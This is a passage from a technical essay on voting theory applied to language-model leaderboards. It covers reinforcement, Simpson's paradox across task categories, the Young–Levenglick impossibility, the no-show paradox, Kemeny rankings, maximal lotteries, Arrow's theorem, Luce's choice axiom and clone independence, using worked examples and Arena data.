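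Noothigattu and colleagues call this behaviour "perfectly sensible", with reason. Neither group alone had the evidence that puts C above A, because the first never compared B with A and the second never compared C with B. Both groups put A ahead using different, incomplete data, so their agreement is a weaker reason to keep A ahead than it would be if both had compared every pair.

The example depends on unequal comparison counts. On a balanced tally, Bradley–Terry ranks models by total wins. Pooling two balanced tallies gives another balanced tally, in which each model's wins are the sum of its wins in the two groups. A model with more wins than another in both groups therefore also has more in the pool, even if one group is much larger.

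This protection comes from the logistic curve. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses the normal curve, can violate reinforcement even on balanced tallies. Noothigattu and colleagues drew random pairs of balanced tallies for three models and found violations in about 1.5 per cent of them. They note that this rate rises with the number of models, because there are more pairs of models whose ranking can violate reinforcement.

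### Maximum likelihood over rankings and over scores

The failure may seem surprising, because *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012; first presented in 2005) shows that maximum likelihood implies reinforcement. Conitzer and Sandholm assume that there is a correct outcome and that each vote is a noisy reading of it, independent of the others and equally reliable. A maximum likelihood rule picks the outcome that makes the votes most probable. The probability of the pooled votes is the product of the probabilities of each group's votes, so an outcome that maximises both factors also maximises the product.

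Reinforcement guarantees agreement on the winner if the outcome is a winner, and on the whole ranking if the outcome is a ranking.

| Rule | Maximum likelihood for the winner | Maximum likelihood for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Borda and other scoring rules | yes | yes |
| Instant-runoff voting | no | yes |
| Copeland | no | no |

In one noise model that suits the Borda count, the probability of a judge's ranking is proportional to 2^s, where s is the number of points the ranking gives the correct winner. Multiplying these probabilities across judges adds the points, so the most likely winner is the model with the highest Borda score. Kemeny's rule gives the maximum likelihood ranking under Condorcet's assumption that a judge orders each pair correctly with the same probability, above one half.

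Conitzer and Sandholm construct two groups that produce the same ranking of five candidates under Copeland's rule but a different winner when pooled, so no noise model of this kind can justify the rule. Without the independence condition, one can construct a noise model for any rule.

Bradley–Terry produces a full list of scores, and the evaluator reads the ranking off that list. The product argument therefore guarantees only that if two groups yield identical scores, the pool yields those scores too, however unequal the comparison counts. In the counterexample, both groups put C 0.41 below A, but one puts B far below A and C, and the other puts B far above them. Since no single list of scores is best for both groups, the argument does not determine the order of A and C in the pool.

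### Reversals across task categories

An evaluator can apply the axiom to judgments grouped by task as well as by judge. A simple win percentage can then violate reinforcement, even when the judgments contain no cycle and no statistical model is used. Suppose two models have the following records.

| | Coding | Writing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 (90%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 39 of 110 (35%) |
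| B | 80 of 100 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 82 of 110 (75%) |

A has the higher win rate in both categories but trails B by 39 percentage points overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. This happens because most of A's comparisons were in writing, where both models usually lose, and most of B's were in coding, where both usually win.

The pooled ranking is much less justified here than in the previous example, where pooling combined evidence about different pairs of models. Here it mostly reflects which tasks each model happened to receive. Choosing a weight for each category and applying the same weights to every model fixes this. With equal weights, A averages 60 per cent and B 50 per cent, and A stays ahead whatever the weights are.

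Bradley–Terry does not prevent this reversal. Suppose all these comparisons were against the same third model, C. The fitted strengths then reproduce each model's share of wins against C exactly, so A is ahead of B in each category but behind B in the pooled data. If A had won 60 of 100 comparisons in writing and B had won 11 of 20, both categories would give the ranking A, B, C, but the pooled data would give B, A, C. Bradley–Terry can therefore violate all three versions of reinforcement, and so can the win-rate rule when comparison counts are unequal.

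Arena's correction for unequal sampling would not help here. It changes how much each pair of models counts in the fit, but it doesn't change the mix of tasks within a pair, which distorts A's share of wins against C.

Maximal lotteries have a similar limitation. Khalaf and colleagues state that if the same lottery is maximal for two groups, it is also maximal for any weighted average of their margins. But each group's weight must be the same for every pair, and it may not be when raw votes are pooled. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 80 per cent of the votes in the first group and 60 per cent in the second. The maximal lottery gives each model a probability of one third in both groups. If the first group casts 900 of the 1,000 votes on A and B but 100 of the 1,000 on each other pair, pooling the votes raises C's probability to 54 per cent.

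*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) describes a way to make the weights explicit. Its method estimates separate Bradley–Terry scores for each prompt. To rank models for a particular use, the evaluator specifies a distribution of prompts, averages the predicted win rates over it, and fits one Bradley–Terry model to the averages. If this last fit weights every pair of models equally, it ranks models by their average predicted win rate, so a model that is stronger than another on every prompt also ranks above it.

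### Evidence from real leaderboards

Analyses of Arena data show large differences between categories, but the best-known results do not show a reversal, in which one model leads another in every category and still trails it overall.

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, fitted separate Bradley–Terry rankings to Arena votes in different languages, using 89,193 decisive votes on 52 models. In the rankings for separate language families, each of the top five models overall was on average 5 to 14 places from its overall rank, and Grok 4 came last among Afro-Asiatic languages. Some of this difference is probably noise, because they ranked the models for any group with at least 50 votes, which can mean about two appearances per model. They mention Simpson's paradox as a parallel, but they report disagreement between groups, and reinforcement applies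 only when groups agree.

The same is true of *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), which compares win rates by topic. None of the eight Claude models in its data made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for one category. An AI model that examined the winning answers attributed their success to precision with structured data, which few of the prompts required. Khalaf and colleagues found that users writing in languages other than English preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Opus 4 Thinking, which was stronger overall. In both cases, the overall result agrees with the results for some groups but contradicts those for others.

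Arena's design makes a complete reversal less likely between models on the site at the same time. If the site draws models without regard to the prompt, they should all face roughly the same mix of tasks. The risk is greater for models that collected their votes in different periods, because the mix of prompts changes. Singh and colleagues simulated a retired model and showed that such a change can alter a ranking, though they did not document a reversal on the live leaderboard. An operator could check for reversals by comparing each pair's order within every category with its overall order.

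## Why Condorcet-consistency and reinforcement conflict

*A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (Young and Levenglick, 1977) proves that no rule for picking winners from three or more models can satisfy both Condorcet-consistency and the winners version of reinforcement. An evaluator therefore has to give up Condorcet-consistency, apply reinforcement only to whole rankings, or accept a lottery over models instead of a winner.

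### A proof with 11 judges

Group 1 has six judges. Two rank the models A > B > C, two rank them B > C > A, and two rank them C > A > B. Group 2 has five judges. Three rank the models A > C > B, and two rank them C > B > A.

| | A against B | A against C | B against C | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 4–2 | 2–4 | 4–2 | none |
| Group 2 | 3–2 | 3–2 | 0–5 | A |
| Pooled | 7–4 | 5–6 | 4–7 | C |

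Suppose that a rule satisfies anonymity, neutrality, Condorcet-consistency and reinforcement.

1. In group 1, renaming A as B, B as C and C as A only exchanges the judges' rankings. Anonymity and neutrality therefore force a three-way tie, so A is one of the winners.
2. In group 2, A beats both other models, so Condorcet-consistency makes A the only winner.
3. A is the only model that wins in both groups, so reinforcement makes A the only winner in the pool.
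4. In the pool, C beats A by 6 to 5 and B by 7 to 4, so Condorcet-consistency makes C the only winner. This contradicts step 3.

The contradiction comes from the cycle in group 1. Each model has six wins there, so the group as a whole favours no model. But its 4 to 2 majority for C over A still counts when the groups are pooled, and it outweighs A's 3 to 2 majority over C in group 2. Uneven data cannot explain the contradiction, because each group compares every pair equally often.

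### Which premises the proof needs

Anonymity and neutrality shorten the proof but are not needed for it. If a rule named B alone as the winner of group 1, one could relabel group 2 so that B was its Condorcet winner, and the same contradiction would follow. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) presents a proof of this kind with nine judges. It keeps group 1 and replaces group 2 with two judges who rank A > C > B and one who ranks C > A > B. A is the Condorcet winner for those three judges, but when the groups are pooled, C beats each of the others by 5 to 4.

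The nine-judge proof also needs only half of reinforcement, namely that any model that wins in both groups must be among the winners when the groups are pooled. Stronger premises allow a proof with fewer judges.

| Premises in addition to Condorcet-consistency | Judges needed for a conflict |
|---|---|
| Models that win in both groups also win in the pool | 9 |
| Full reinforcement | 8 |
| Full reinforcement, anonymity and neutrality | 5 |

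Brandt and colleagues found the figure of eight judges with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can hold together. Their only readable proof for eight judges also assumes that the rule is anonymous. None of the figures can be lower, because for smaller numbers of judges they found Condorcet-consistent rules that meet the other conditions.

The proof also assumes that the rule must select a winner even when majorities cycle. A model that is the Condorcet winner in two groups beats every other model in both, and therefore in the pool, so a conflict can arise only when at least one group has no Condorcet winner. Studies of Arena votes tend to find an undefeated model at the top of the pooled tally, but a smaller group, such as the users of one language, may not have an undefeated model.

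Young and Levenglick's proof shows that any tally in which every model loses to some other model is enough to cause a conflict. Suppose *n* judges produce such a tally, and the rule names A the winner although B beats A by a margin of *m*. By reinforcement, A also wins when the tally is doubled. Suppose *n* + *m* judges who rank A first and B second then join, along with *n* judges who rank B first and A second. A is the Condorcet winner among the added judges, so by reinforcement A should win in the pool. But B led A by 2*m* in the doubled tally and loses only *m* of that lead, so B still beats A. B also beats every other model, because all the added judges prefer B to them. B is therefore the pool's Condorcet winner, and Condorcet-consistency requires B to win instead of A. An operator could avoid the conflict by leaving first place vacant whenever every model loses to another, but users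 would then get no answer in the cases where they most need a rule.

### The no-show paradox

In a related result, the economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that if a Condorcet-consistent rule always names a single winner and there are at least four models, a judge can sometimes get a winner they prefer by not voting. This is called the no-show paradox. It violates the participation axiom, which requires that a judge who submits a ranking never gets a worse winner than if they had not voted.

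Black's rule, which chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, can produce the paradox with only three models. Suppose four judges rank them B > A > C, three rank them A > C > B and one ranks them C > B > A. B beats A by 5 to 3 but ties 4 to 4 with C, so there is no Condorcet winner, and A wins with a Borda count of 10, against 9 for B and 5 for C. If a ninth judge adds the ranking A > B > C, B beats both A and C by 5 to 4. Black's rule then chooses B, so adding the ninth judge's ranking makes that judge's favourite, A, lose.

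Moulin showed that with three models, the maximin rule avoids the paradox if it breaks ties in a fixed order. This rule picks the model whose worst head-to-head margin is highest. For three models, it has the same winners as Kemeny's rule. Assuming that doubling the judges never changes the result, Brandt and colleagues prove that a Condorcet-consistent rule for three models can avoid the paradox only if it always chooses from the maximin winners.

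With four models, no Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies participation once there are enough judges. Moulin's proof used 25 judges. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) lowered this to 12 with a computer-aided proof. It also showed that 12 is the minimum for four models by finding a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation for up to 11 judges, though the rule was known only as a lookup table. Five models have 120 possible rankings, too many for the search, so the paper left open whether the impossibility then holds with fewer than 12 judges.

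The Borda count satisfies participation, because a judge's ranking never gives fewer points to a model the judge likes better. But this guarantee applies to complete rankings, and arenas collect single comparisons. In the example above, the ninth judge's votes for A over B and for A over C would do no harm, but the vote for B over C makes A lose. Under the win-rate rule, too, an honest vote for B over C can move B above the judge's favourite, A.

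To exploit the paradox, a judge has to care which model wins and know roughly how others have voted. Most anonymous volunteers on an arena probably don't meet these conditions. A developer's employees might, but the arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so they would have to recognise the models by their style. Paid judges usually have no stake in the result, and if they are paid per comparison, withholding one costs them money.

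The paradox matters even when nobody votes strategically. If an operator recruits one more judge, the leading model may lose first place even though that judge ranks it first. The winner can therefore depend on when the operator stops recruiting, in a way that is hard to justify to the losing model's developer.

### Three rules that avoid the contradiction

The win-rate rule, Kemeny's rule and maximal lotteries each avoid the contradiction in a different way. In the 11-judge example they give these results.

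| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | A, B and C tied | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| Kemeny | A, B, C tied with B, C, A and C, A, B | A, C, B | C, A, B |
| Maximal lottery | one third each | A | C |

### Giving up the majority requirement

The win-rate rule satisfies reinforcement on these tallies because it puts C, not A, first in group 2, where C has seven wins, A has six and B has two. C has more wins than A, despite losing to A by 3 to 2, because all five judges prefer C to B and only three prefer A to B. C also comes first in the pool, with 13 wins to A's 12 and B's 8. Bradley–Terry gives the same orders because every pair has the same number of comparisons.

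The drawback is that three of the five judges in group 2 prefer A to the model that the rule puts first. Changing the points for each place would not solve this problem in general. Brandt and colleagues cite Peter Fishburn's example of seven judges: three rank the models A > B > C, two rank them B > C > A, one B > A > C and one C > A > B. A beats both other models by 4 to 3. But A and B have three first places each, and B has three second places to A's two, so B wins under any rule that gives more points for each higher place.

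### Requiring agreement on whole rankings

Kemeny's rule puts the Condorcet winner first in both group 2 and the pool, but it satisfies only the whole-ranking version of reinforcement. Under this version, a result can include several tied rankings, and if the two groups' results share any rankings, the pool's result must consist of exactly those. In the example, three rankings tie in group 1, each agreeing with 10 of the 18 judgments. Group 2's only ranking, A > C > B, is not one of them. A comes first in at least one ranking from each group, but the groups share no complete ranking, so the axiom does not restrict the pool's result.

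Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny's is the only neutral rule that satisfies this version of reinforcement together with a majority condition. Zwicker (2004), in *Note on an Extension of a Theorem of Saari and Merlin*, states the condition in two parts:

- If a majority prefers A to B, no ranking in the result puts B immediately above A.
- If A and B draw, and a ranking in the result has them next to each other, then the same ranking with A and B exchanged is also in the result.

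The first part implies Condorcet-consistency, because any model placed immediately above a Condorcet winner would have lost to it. The first part also implies pairwise majority consistency.

For three models, the theorem has a short proof.

1. If every pair draws, all the rankings tie, because exchanging neighbours can turn any ranking into any other. By reinforcement, adding such a set of judgments to a group doesn't change the group's result.
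2. Only margins matter. Suppose that two groups have the same margins, and a third has the opposite margins. Every pair draws when the third group joins either of the other two. Pooling all three must therefore give the first group's result and also the second's, so the two results are the same.
3. Suppose that Kemeny's rule returns A > B > C, possibly tied with other rankings. The margins are then a sum of at most four simple parts: a lead of A over B alone, a lead of B over C alone, a lead of A over C alone, and an even cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.
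4. The axioms determine the result for each part. If the only lead is A's over B, the result is all three rankings with A above B. For the even cycle, it is A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B.
5. The ranking A > B > C is in every part's result, so reinforcement determines the result for the sum. Kemeny's rule satisfies the same axioms, so it must give this result.

Young and Levenglick extend the theorem to longer lists by induction and a geometric argument.

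The whole-ranking axiom offers little protection in practice because it would apply to Arena's text leaderboard only if two groups of users agreed on the order of all 427 models.

The other drawback is the amount of computation required, since the number of possible rankings grows quickly with the number of models. But only cycles require a search. If every model in one set beats every model outside it, Kemeny's rule puts the whole set on top, and a program can rank the set and the remaining models separately. A long leaderboard with a few short cycles may therefore be easy to rank exactly.

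### Soft Condorcet Optimization

When exact computation is too slow, one can look for an approximate Kemeny ranking. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, give each model a numerical rating and adjust the ratings to reduce a total penalty. A judgment in which model *i* beats model *j* adds

1 / (1 + e^((s(i) − s(j)) / τ)),

where s(i) and s(j) are the ratings and τ controls how sharply the curve rises. The penalty is close to 0 if the ratings clearly agree with the judgment and close to 1 if they clearly contradict it. The total is therefore a smooth version of the number of contradicted judgments, which Kemeny's rule minimises.

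Bradley–Terry uses the same curve, but its penalty is minus the logarithm of the predicted chance of the result. The penalty is 4.6 if the ratings gave the actual winner a 1 per cent chance, and 9.2 if they gave it a 0.01 per cent chance. With τ = 1, the Soft Condorcet penalty is about 1 in both cases. Bradley–Terry ratings are therefore more likely to contradict a narrow majority when doing so fits a large one more closely.

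A Condorcet winner has a positive margin over every other model, so raising its rating always reduces the total penalty, and the best ratings give it the highest rating allowed. On the first section's table of three models, with ratings between 0 and 100 and τ = 1, the best ratings are 100 for A, 51 for B and 0 for C, whereas Bradley–Terry puts B first. The gap between A and B is nearly equal to the gap between B and C, even though A beat B by 11 to 9 and B beat C by 18 to 2, so these ratings indicate only the order of the models.

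The guarantee applies to the best possible ratings, but gradient descent, the usual search method, can stop at worse ones. The study tested gradient descent on 12,680 sets of rankings from elections, sports and other sources. When there was a Condorcet winner, it ranked first in 92 to 100 per cent of cases for lists of up to 500 items, depending on their length, and in 56 per cent of cases for longer lists. For lists of up to ten items, where the exact Kemeny ranking was available, the resulting ranking disagreed with it on an average of at most 4.3 per cent of pairs. The study also describes a second penalty function that has no false minima but can put another model above the Condorcet winner.

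The study also used the method to predict results in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, from 31,049 games. At its best, the method misordered an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players in a game, compared with 8.34 for Elo. This comparison slightly favours the new method, because 8.10 is its lowest error on the test games and its error rose again with further training.

### Returning a lottery

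A maximal lottery is the solution of a game between two players. Each secretly picks a model, and the second player pays the first the margin by which the first player's model beat the second's. If the margin is negative, the first player pays. Write M(x,y) for the margin of model *x* over model *y*. A lottery that picks model *x* with probability p(x) is maximal if

Σ over x of p(x) × M(x,y) ≥ 0 for every model *y*.

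A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over models that does not lose on average to any model, and therefore not to any other lottery. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that one exists, and linear programming finds one efficiently. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only maximal lottery gives it probability 1.

Group 1 is equivalent to rock, paper, scissors, so each model gets a probability of one third. Group 2 gives A a probability of 1, and the pool gives C a probability of 1. No lottery is maximal for both groups, so reinforcement for lotteries does not constrain the pooled result, and there is no contradiction.

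*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proves that, given some technical conditions such as continuity, this method is the only one that satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. Population consistency requires that any lottery chosen by both of two groups is also chosen when the groups are pooled. Composition consistency concerns near-copies of a model, which the next section discusses. A weaker condition on near-copies is enough if one also requires Condorcet-consistency. The original theorem described a group only by the proportion of judges with each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) proves it for groups with a definite number of judges, but still assumes an unlimited supply of possible models.

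Randomness alone does not reconcile the axioms. Choosing the favourite of a randomly drawn judge also satisfies population consistency, but in the pool it selects C, the Condorcet winner, with a probability of only 4/11, less than A's 5/11.

Full reinforcement also requires that pooling the groups adds no lotteries to the ones they share, and maximal lotteries can violate this requirement. Suppose that six judges with the opposite rankings join group 1. Both groups have the same single maximal lottery, but every pair ties in the pool, so every lottery is maximal. This cannot happen in a pool with an odd number of judges, because exactly one lottery is then maximal.

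Maximal lotteries also avoid a form of the no-show paradox. Let p be the maximal lottery without one judge's comparisons, and q the maximal lottery with them. On the other judges' margins, q does not beat p on average, because p is maximal. When this judge's margins are added, q does not lose to p, because q is maximal. So q cannot lose to p on this judge's margins alone. If one model is drawn from each lottery, the judge is therefore at least as likely to prefer the one from q. Moulin's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns rules that always name a single winner.

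### Turning lotteries into a ranking

A lottery usually gives most models a probability of zero, so it cannot serve as a leaderboard. The iterated version described earlier produces a ranking by removing the models with positive probability in each round. The 2023 study by Lanctot and colleagues converts the rounds into scores. A model's score is its probability in the round when it was removed plus the number of rounds that followed.

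They applied this procedure to AgentBench, which tests 25 language models on eight tasks, and treated each task as a judge. It took 17 rounds. GPT-4 scored 17.00, and the next five models scored from 16.00 down to 12.00 in steps of one. Each of these six was the Condorcet winner among the models still on the list. ChatGLM and text-bison-001 followed with 10.56 and 10.43, which shows that they left in the same round.

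Lanctot and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries for evaluation partly because they satisfy both Condorcet-consistency and population consistency. The iterated ranking, however, is not population-consistent. In the 11-judge example, its top tier is all three models for group 1, A alone for group 2, and C for the pool. A is therefore in the top tier for both groups but not for the pool, which is the original conflict.

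### Whether a lottery measures quality

A model's probability in a maximal lottery is a poor measure of its quality. A model that beats every other by 51 to 49 gets a probability of 1, and all the others get 0. When majorities cycle, the probabilities depend on the comparisons in unexpected ways. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

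| A against B | B against C | C against A | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–6 | 12–8 | 12–8 | A 25%, B 25%, C 50% |
| 16–4 | 12–8 | 12–8 | A 20%, B 20%, C 60% |

When two judges switch from B to A, A's probability falls and C's rises. This violates monotonicity if we treat the probability as a score. The change makes sense in the game, because A's larger lead over B makes B a riskier choice and C a better reply to A. But a developer could not read A's probability as a measure of how well A performed.

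A lottery is more useful as a decision. Brandl and colleagues note that people may accept one more readily for small, repeated choices, and that the probabilities can also represent shares of time or money. For example, a company could split its users' requests among three models in the proportions of the first row. In simulations that Brandl and colleagues cite, with up to 30 options, maximal lotteries gave positive probability to fewer than four options on average, so such a split would usually involve only a few models.

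Language models already choose their answers at random, so one can also train a model to produce a maximal lottery over answers. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that Nash learning from human feedback, a training method based on the same kind of game, approximates one. In one of the paper's examples, three people rank colours blue, red, green and two rank them red, green, blue. Standard RLHF favours red, which has seven pairwise wins to blue's six, while the maximal lottery assigns all probability to blue.

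If people's preferences form an evenly balanced cycle, the lottery gives each answer equally often, whereas a reward model may favour one because of chance differences in training. But when there is a Condorcet winner, even by a narrow majority, the lottery always gives that answer. In the colour example, two of the five people would never see their favourite. A later section covers robust lotteries, which account for differences between groups of users.

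## How other models on the list affect a ranking (independence and clones)

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the order of two models depend only on the judgments between those two. The win-rate rule and Bradley–Terry violate it, as does every other neutral rule that works from a tally, except the one that always ties all the models. Independence of clones, a weaker axiom, requires only that adding a copy of a listed model leave the rest of the ranking unchanged. Some rules satisfy this, but the win-rate rule and Bradley–Terry do not, so a developer can gain places by entering the same model more than once.

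### How a weak model can decide first place

In the first section's table, A beats B 11 to 9, A beats C 11 to 9, and B beats C 18 to 2. Without C on the list, only the 20 judgments between A and B would remain, and Copeland, Kemeny, the win-rate rule and Bradley–Terry would all put A first. With C on the list, the win-rate rule and Bradley–Terry put B first, even though the judgments between A and B are the same and C comes last under all four rules.

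The axiom also applies when the list stays the same but votes on other pairs change. B needs at least 14 wins in its 20 comparisons with C to overtake A. With 12, it would finish behind A by 21 wins to 22. A few judgments about B and C therefore determine the order of A and B.

*Beyond Arrow* reports a similar reversal in benchmark data, with metrics as the voters. It ranked 15 models on world history questions by their average place on accuracy, running time and output length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. After Llama 2 was added, GPT-3.5 came fourth and Claude 3 Opus fifth. Llama 2 was the least accurate of the 16 models, but its running time fell between those of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, which moved Claude 3 Opus, the slower of the two, down a place on that metric. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

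Adding one model affects a ranking less when the list is long. With 427 models and equal numbers of comparisons, a new model is one of 426 opponents, so it can change the gap between two other models' average win rates by only about a quarter of a percentage point. But adjacent models near the top of Arena's list are often closer together than that.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved that with three or more models and at least two judges, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

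- It returns a ranking, possibly with ties, for every combination of rankings that the judges might have.
- It ranks A above B whenever every judge prefers A to B.
- It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- It has no dictator, meaning a judge whose preferences the ranking always follows.

An anonymous rule cannot have a dictator, so an anonymous rule must give up either independence or respect for unanimity.

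A shorter argument is enough for rules that work from a tally.

1. By independence, the order of A and B depends only on the votes between them, so the rule treats every pair as a separate two-model contest.
2. By May's theorem, a rule that is also anonymous, neutral and positively responsive must settle each contest by majority.
3. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 11 to 9, no ranking can follow all three majorities.

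Giving up positive responsiveness doesn't help. All three pairs in this cycle have the same 11 to 9 record, so neutrality and independence require the same verdict on each. Ranking the model with more votes higher produces a cycle, and so does ranking it lower, so the verdict must be a tie. The same argument applies to any other record, even 20 to 0, because unanimous results can also form a cycle when different judges compare different pairs. A neutral rule that satisfies independence must therefore tie every pair on every tally.

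Rules still differ in how often they violate the axiom. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules satisfy it as long as the majorities form an order, because they then rank every pair by its own majority. They can violate it when majorities cycle. Suppose A beats B by 12 to 8, B beats C by 14 to 6, and C beats A by 13 to 7. Without C, Kemeny's rule ranks A above B. With C, it ranks B first, C second and A third, going against the narrowest majority, which prefers A to B. The win-rate rule can violate the axiom even without a cycle, as the running example shows.

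*Beyond Arrow* therefore looks for conditions that prevent cycles. One is single-peakedness, which means the models can be placed on a line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes models less the further they are from it on either side. In the study's benchmark data, 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. Arenas have too few votes per person to check whether human judges' preferences are single-peaked, but they can check the majority preferences directly for cycles.

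### Maskin's weaker condition

Maskin (2022) argues in *Arrow's Theorem, May's Axioms, and Borda's Rule* that independence is stricter than it needs to be to prevent spoilers, which is its usual justification. Spoilers are candidates who change the winner by drawing away first-place votes. In an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40 per cent of voters rank Trump > Kasich > Rubio, 35 per cent rank Kasich > Trump > Rubio, and 25 per cent rank Rubio > Kasich > Trump. Although 60 per cent of voters prefer Kasich to Trump, Trump has the most first places because Rubio takes those of voters who would otherwise have supported Kasich.

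Maskin's modified independence also lets the order of two candidates depend on how many other candidates each voter ranks between them. Nobody in the example ranks Rubio between Trump and Kasich, so Rubio still cannot affect their order. But when a voter does rank a third candidate between two others, the condition allows that to count as evidence of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. Maskin supports this by calculating that, if a voter's ratings of three candidates are independent draws from one distribution, the expected gap between two of the ratings is larger when the third falls between them.

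The running example's tally could come from a group of judges in which seven rank the models B > C > A. If those seven moved C to last place, their ranking would be B > A > C, and A would lead B by 29 wins to 27 instead of trailing by 22 to 27, even though no judge had changed their mind about A and B. Independence forbids this reversal, but modified independence allows it because C no longer lies between B and A for those seven judges.

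Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies modified independence, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and a weak form of reinforcement. Under the weak form, if separate groups all produce the same ranking without ties, the top model in that ranking also comes first when the groups are combined. The central step of the proof uses only three possible rankings.

1. If a third of the judges rank the models A > B > C, a third B > C > A and a third C > A > B, anonymity and neutrality require a tie.
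2. In this case, two thirds of the judges put A directly above B, and one third put B above A with C in between. By modified independence, A and B must tie whenever these shares are the same, however the two thirds divide between A > B > C and C > A > B.
3. By positive responsiveness, A leads B if more than two thirds put A directly above B, and B leads A if fewer do.

A judge who ranks one other model between B and A counts as much as two judges who rank A and B next to each other, as in the Borda count.

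For a leaderboard, modified independence gives up much of the protection that makes independence attractive. It stops new models from splitting first-place votes, but a rule that counts pairwise wins doesn't use first-place votes. In the running example, seven judges rank C in the middle, and C still changes the winner. Llama 2 was likewise between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus on running time. Modified independence permits both effects. Maskin's theorem gives evaluators a reason to choose the win-rate rule only if they already think that the models ranked between two others carry information about how strongly a judge prefers one to the other.

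### Luce's choice axiom

Economists and statisticians also use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a different axiom, which R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under Luce's choice axiom, a person's odds of choosing A over B do not depend on which other options are available. This is an assumption about how people choose, so experiments can test it, whereas Arrow's axiom is a requirement on the rule that combines their choices.

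Bradley–Terry assumes the pairwise form of Luce's axiom, in which odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, A should beat C with odds of 6 to 1. The running example does not fit this pattern, as the sum of its log-odds showed earlier.

Bradley–Terry violates Arrow's axiom because it assumes this product rule. If odds multiply, comparisons with C are evidence about A and B, and the fit uses them. The violation does little harm when the assumption is true, because with enough votes the fit recovers the true strengths whichever other models are on the list. Otherwise, the result can depend on the list no matter how many votes there are.

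### A test on Arena votes

The product rule can be expected to fail for similar options. Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960 that people compare two recordings of the same piece of music on the few details that differ, so the better recording may win more often than their results against other music would suggest. Language models also come in families of near-copies, so the rule may fail for them too.

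Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They sorted pairs of models by how closely related they were and gave each kind of pair a multiplier k:

log-odds that *i* beats *j* = k × (s(i) − s(j)).

Unrelated pairs have k = 1. A larger k means that votes are more one-sided than the scores imply. With k = 1.37, for example, a predicted win rate of 70 per cent becomes 76 per cent.

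| Relation between the models | k, 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | k, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.15 |
| Same developer, other generation | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.17 |

The main estimates come from 1.14 million decisive votes. The 2025 estimates are much less certain because the data contain about a thirteenth as many votes as the earlier log. In one example of the effect, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of 7,797 decisive votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3 per cent. Unrelated models released within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so release timing doesn't explain the effect. Related models also tied more often. When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half a win for each side, the multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

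Xing's model of limited attention, described earlier, suggests the opposite: votes should be less decisive when models are hard to tell apart. The effect could also arise because voters share a taste for some feature of a model family, and the data cannot separate this explanation from comparison on small details.

Correcting for family relationships barely changed the leaderboard, because about 89 per cent of votes were between unrelated models. Scores moved by 2.2 points on average and 8 at most, no model moved more than three places, and no two related models swapped order. The failure matters more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one. Votes between the two versions are better for measuring this than leaderboard scores, and in simulations about 260 such votes estimated the win rate to within 3 percentage points.

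Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes cannot fully test Luce's axiom. Bakshi and colleagues therefore had four language models choose between two or three answers to 200 prompts, in 138,400 judgments. When a judge was choosing between answers from models S and T, adding an answer from a relative of S, rather than from an unrelated model of similar strength, raised the odds of T over S by about 10 per cent. The relative took votes disproportionately from S, contrary to the axiom. Within single prompts the shift was about 3 per cent, and its interval included zero. Part of the pooled effect may therefore come from related models doing well and badly on the same prompts.

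### Independence of clones

Nicolaus Tideman introduced independence of clones in 1987. In an election, clones are candidates whom every voter ranks together, with no other candidate in between. The axiom requires that adding or removing a clone not change which of the other candidates wins, or whether the winner is one of the clones. In a tally of pairwise judgments, the closest equivalent is two models with the same record against every other model. The natural requirement for a leaderboard is that adding such a copy not change the order of the existing models.

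Independence of clones is weaker than independence of irrelevant alternatives because it restricts only the effect of copies. Lanctot and colleagues list three Condorcet-consistent methods that satisfy it: maximal lotteries, Schulze's method and Tideman's ranked pairs. Ranked pairs accepts majorities one at a time, from largest to smallest, and skips any that would complete a cycle. The Borda count, Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule do not satisfy independence of clones.

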